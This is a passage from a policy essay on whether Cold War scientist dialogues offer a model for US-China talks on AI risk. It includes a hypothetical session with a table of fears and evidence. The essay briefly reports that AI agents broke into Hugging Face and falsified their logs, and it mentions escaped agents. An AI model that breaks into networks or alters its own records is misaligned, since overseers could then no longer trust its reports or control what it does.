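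The fear of being disarmed is further from the official agenda. None of the topics Bessent has named covers what a large lead in AI might do to the other side's nuclear forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. An unofficial group could do this work without waiting for permission to negotiate. It also needs to be done soon. Liao says the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents, and a commander in a hurry is more likely to accept a machine's recommendation.

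The networks are harder to judge. The Brookings–Tsinghua group has already lasted more than half as long as Doty's study group did. The safety scientists held four meetings in less than two years, and several people came back. But the official dialogue runs under the two countries' trade consultations, so a quarrel about tariffs could interrupt it, much as the Vietnam War delayed the study group. In 1996, Kubbig thought China's Foreign Ministry would be the best body to approach. Officials who handle trade and finance now lead the AI talks, and people with experience of arms control may have little part in them.

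Most of the interests Washington and Beijing share on AI concern third parties or accidents. Neither government wants a criminal group to have a model that can design a pathogen, or an escaped agent to shut down a hospital. Kubbig thought the most the two governments could manage in the 1990s was to "reserve differences and seek common ground", and he found the parallel with Soviet-American relations in the early 1960s striking. That phrase also describes the 2026 agenda quite well.

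The two governments have much less common ground on the competition itself. On 4 December the Chinese foreign ministry complained of a "technological iron curtain" after Washington tightened its controls on chips, and the restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former American National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He thought China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to accept limits. The two governments also want different forums. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the foreign ministry's spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed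 "any form of globalist regulation".

Beijing recently proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained on sensitive data and can be used for hacking. The proposal may be retaliation for the American chip controls, or it may mean that Chinese officials, like American ones, don't want powerful hacking tools to spread. An unofficial group could usefully ask which it is.

### Access, trust and an opening in policy

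The missile-defence talks suggest three further conditions. The scientists needed access to leaders, frequent contact with people they trusted, and a moment when their governments already had reasons to change policy.

Some Chinese participants in the AI dialogues have good access to their government. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who took part in the Beijing meeting on AI safety, has led an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. Access on the American side looks weaker. Bengio, the best-known Western participant, is Canadian, and the meetings' statements call for the kind of international rules that Trump rejects. In the 1960s, several of the American scientists advised the White House, while the Soviet scientists' access was in doubt. If Washington ignores the Western academics in the AI dialogues, the meetings could change minds without changing American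 policy.

The official talks have the opposite problem. He Lifeng and Bessent can reach their presidents easily, but neither is a specialist in AI, and what they say commits their governments. One possible remedy is to let officials listen to specialists without having to state a position, as the observers at the back of the room did in Moscow in 1967.

Frequent contact is possible because researchers in the two countries read each other's papers and go to many of the same conferences. Trust is harder to build. The study group's first meeting, which may have helped to change Millionshchikov's mind, lasted twelve days, and few people running an AI laboratory would give up that much time. They may not be free to travel either. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly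 for fear that they might reveal confidential information. Soviet delegates at Pugwash could discuss ideas that they could not endorse in a signed statement, and joint public statements make it harder to test an idea without committing to it.

Current policy does offer an opening for dialogues on AI. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and in Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The two militaries discussed crisis communication in Washington early in November and safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The military talks are mainly about ships and aircraft, but officers already trying to prevent accidents at sea would be good people to consult about an AI agent that breaks into a military network.

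The opening does not extend to slowing AI down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Soviet leaders in 1968 had reason to be disappointed with their missile defence, but neither American nor Chinese leaders seem disappointed with AI.

### A hypothetical session

Suppose six Americans and six Chinese meet for two days, with an engineer from an AI company, a retired officer and a nuclear weapons specialist on each side. Nobody will publish a statement. The chair asks each side to name a fear, the assumption behind it, and the evidence that would reduce it.

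The retired Chinese officer begins by saying he fears that an American lead in AI of a year or two would let Washington find China's mobile missiles and cripple the networks that control them. An American asks what he is assuming, and their discussion brings out two assumptions. The first is that AI can reliably pick out a hidden launcher, and the second is that the American armed forces would use the companies' best models to do this. The specialists can partly test the first assumption together by taking public satellite images, hiding model launchers among decoys, and seeing how often a publicly available system finds them. They would learn little about secret sensors, but both sides would have seen the same failures. The second assumption is about intentions, and an American promise not to attack nuclear command networks would help only if the Chinese believed it.

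The American engineer fears that a Chinese company will release a model that helps criminals attack hospitals or make a pathogen. She assumes that Chinese developers test less carefully than her company does. Her Chinese counterpart reasonably objects that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American. Both companies could run the same harmless test tasks and compare their methods. An example of a release delayed after a bad result would be more convincing than any description of a company's rules.

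The engineers then discover that they all fear an agent from one country will break into a network in the other and the victim will mistake the accident for an attack. Logs would help to show that the break-in was accidental, but the agents at Hugging Face falsified theirs. They therefore propose that laboratories keep a second record out of the agent's reach, and agree in advance which parts to share.

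| Fear | Assumption behind it | Evidence that would reduce it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American lead could disarm China | AI can find hidden launchers, and the military would use it to do so | A joint trial with public images and decoys; a declared ban on attacking nuclear command networks | Secret sensors, and doubts about the promise |
| A Chinese release could arm criminals | Chinese developers test too little | Results on shared test tasks; examples of delayed releases | Models that companies don't disclose |
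| The victim of an accident could take it for an attack | Agents act on government orders | Quick notice, with records the agent could not alter | A real attack that its author calls an accident |

The session would fail if participants used general remarks to hide what they were not allowed to say, because the others could not tell secrecy from ignorance, as with Tallinn in 1967. A useful rule would require participants who cannot answer a question to say whether they don't know the answer or aren't allowed to give it, though some governments would forbid even that.

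Evidence could not settle everything. Kubbig says that the missile-defence debates were partly about whether the technology was feasible and desirable, and partly about how each side wanted to live with the other. The trial with satellite images helps with questions of feasibility, but it does not address the suspicions of a Chinese officer who thinks that the United States wants permanent dominance, or of an American who thinks the same of China.

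### Does the comparison mislead?

The precedent probably makes such dialogues look more effective than they usually are. People who recommend dialogues on AI cite Pugwash and the ABM Treaty because they are the famous success, but most private talks between rivals are not followed by a treaty. Even in this case, the evidence that the scientists changed Soviet policy is weak. The example can help explain how a dialogue might work, but a single case is not enough to estimate how often dialogues succeed.

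The Americans at Udaipur also had the advantage of bringing an argument that many of their Soviet listeners had not considered, at a time when the two groups had few other ways to meet. AI scientists have no such advantage now, because the dangers of advanced AI are already discussed in newspapers, company reports and presidential speeches in both China and the United States. An official in either country who is not persuaded has probably already heard those dangers explained.

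The most serious objection to applying this precedent to AI is that governments would have to give up much more. The ABM Treaty stopped two governments from building missile defences that worked badly, cost a great deal and earned nothing. AI already makes money and helps people do their jobs, and both governments expect it to make them stronger. Persuading them to limit it would be more like persuading the Soviet Union to give up its missiles in 1964, which Pugwash also tried and failed to do.

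These objections apply mainly to the hope that scientists will persuade two governments to slow down. They apply less to the smaller things the old dialogues did, such as finding out which fear lay behind a position, or making a concession easier to announce, as the 1987 Moscow forum may have done for Gorbachev. A private group could help define what counts as a reportable AI incident even if neither government ever agreed to train a smaller model.

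The closest counterpart to the ABM Treaty may therefore be a limit that both sides can accept easily. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. Neither seems to have wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so neither gave up much. The broader understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen would require them to give up more, because it covers weapons and operations in which speed matters. The two governments would still have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much a human must do to count as involved. Officers and engineers from both countries could start working on those definitions in private.
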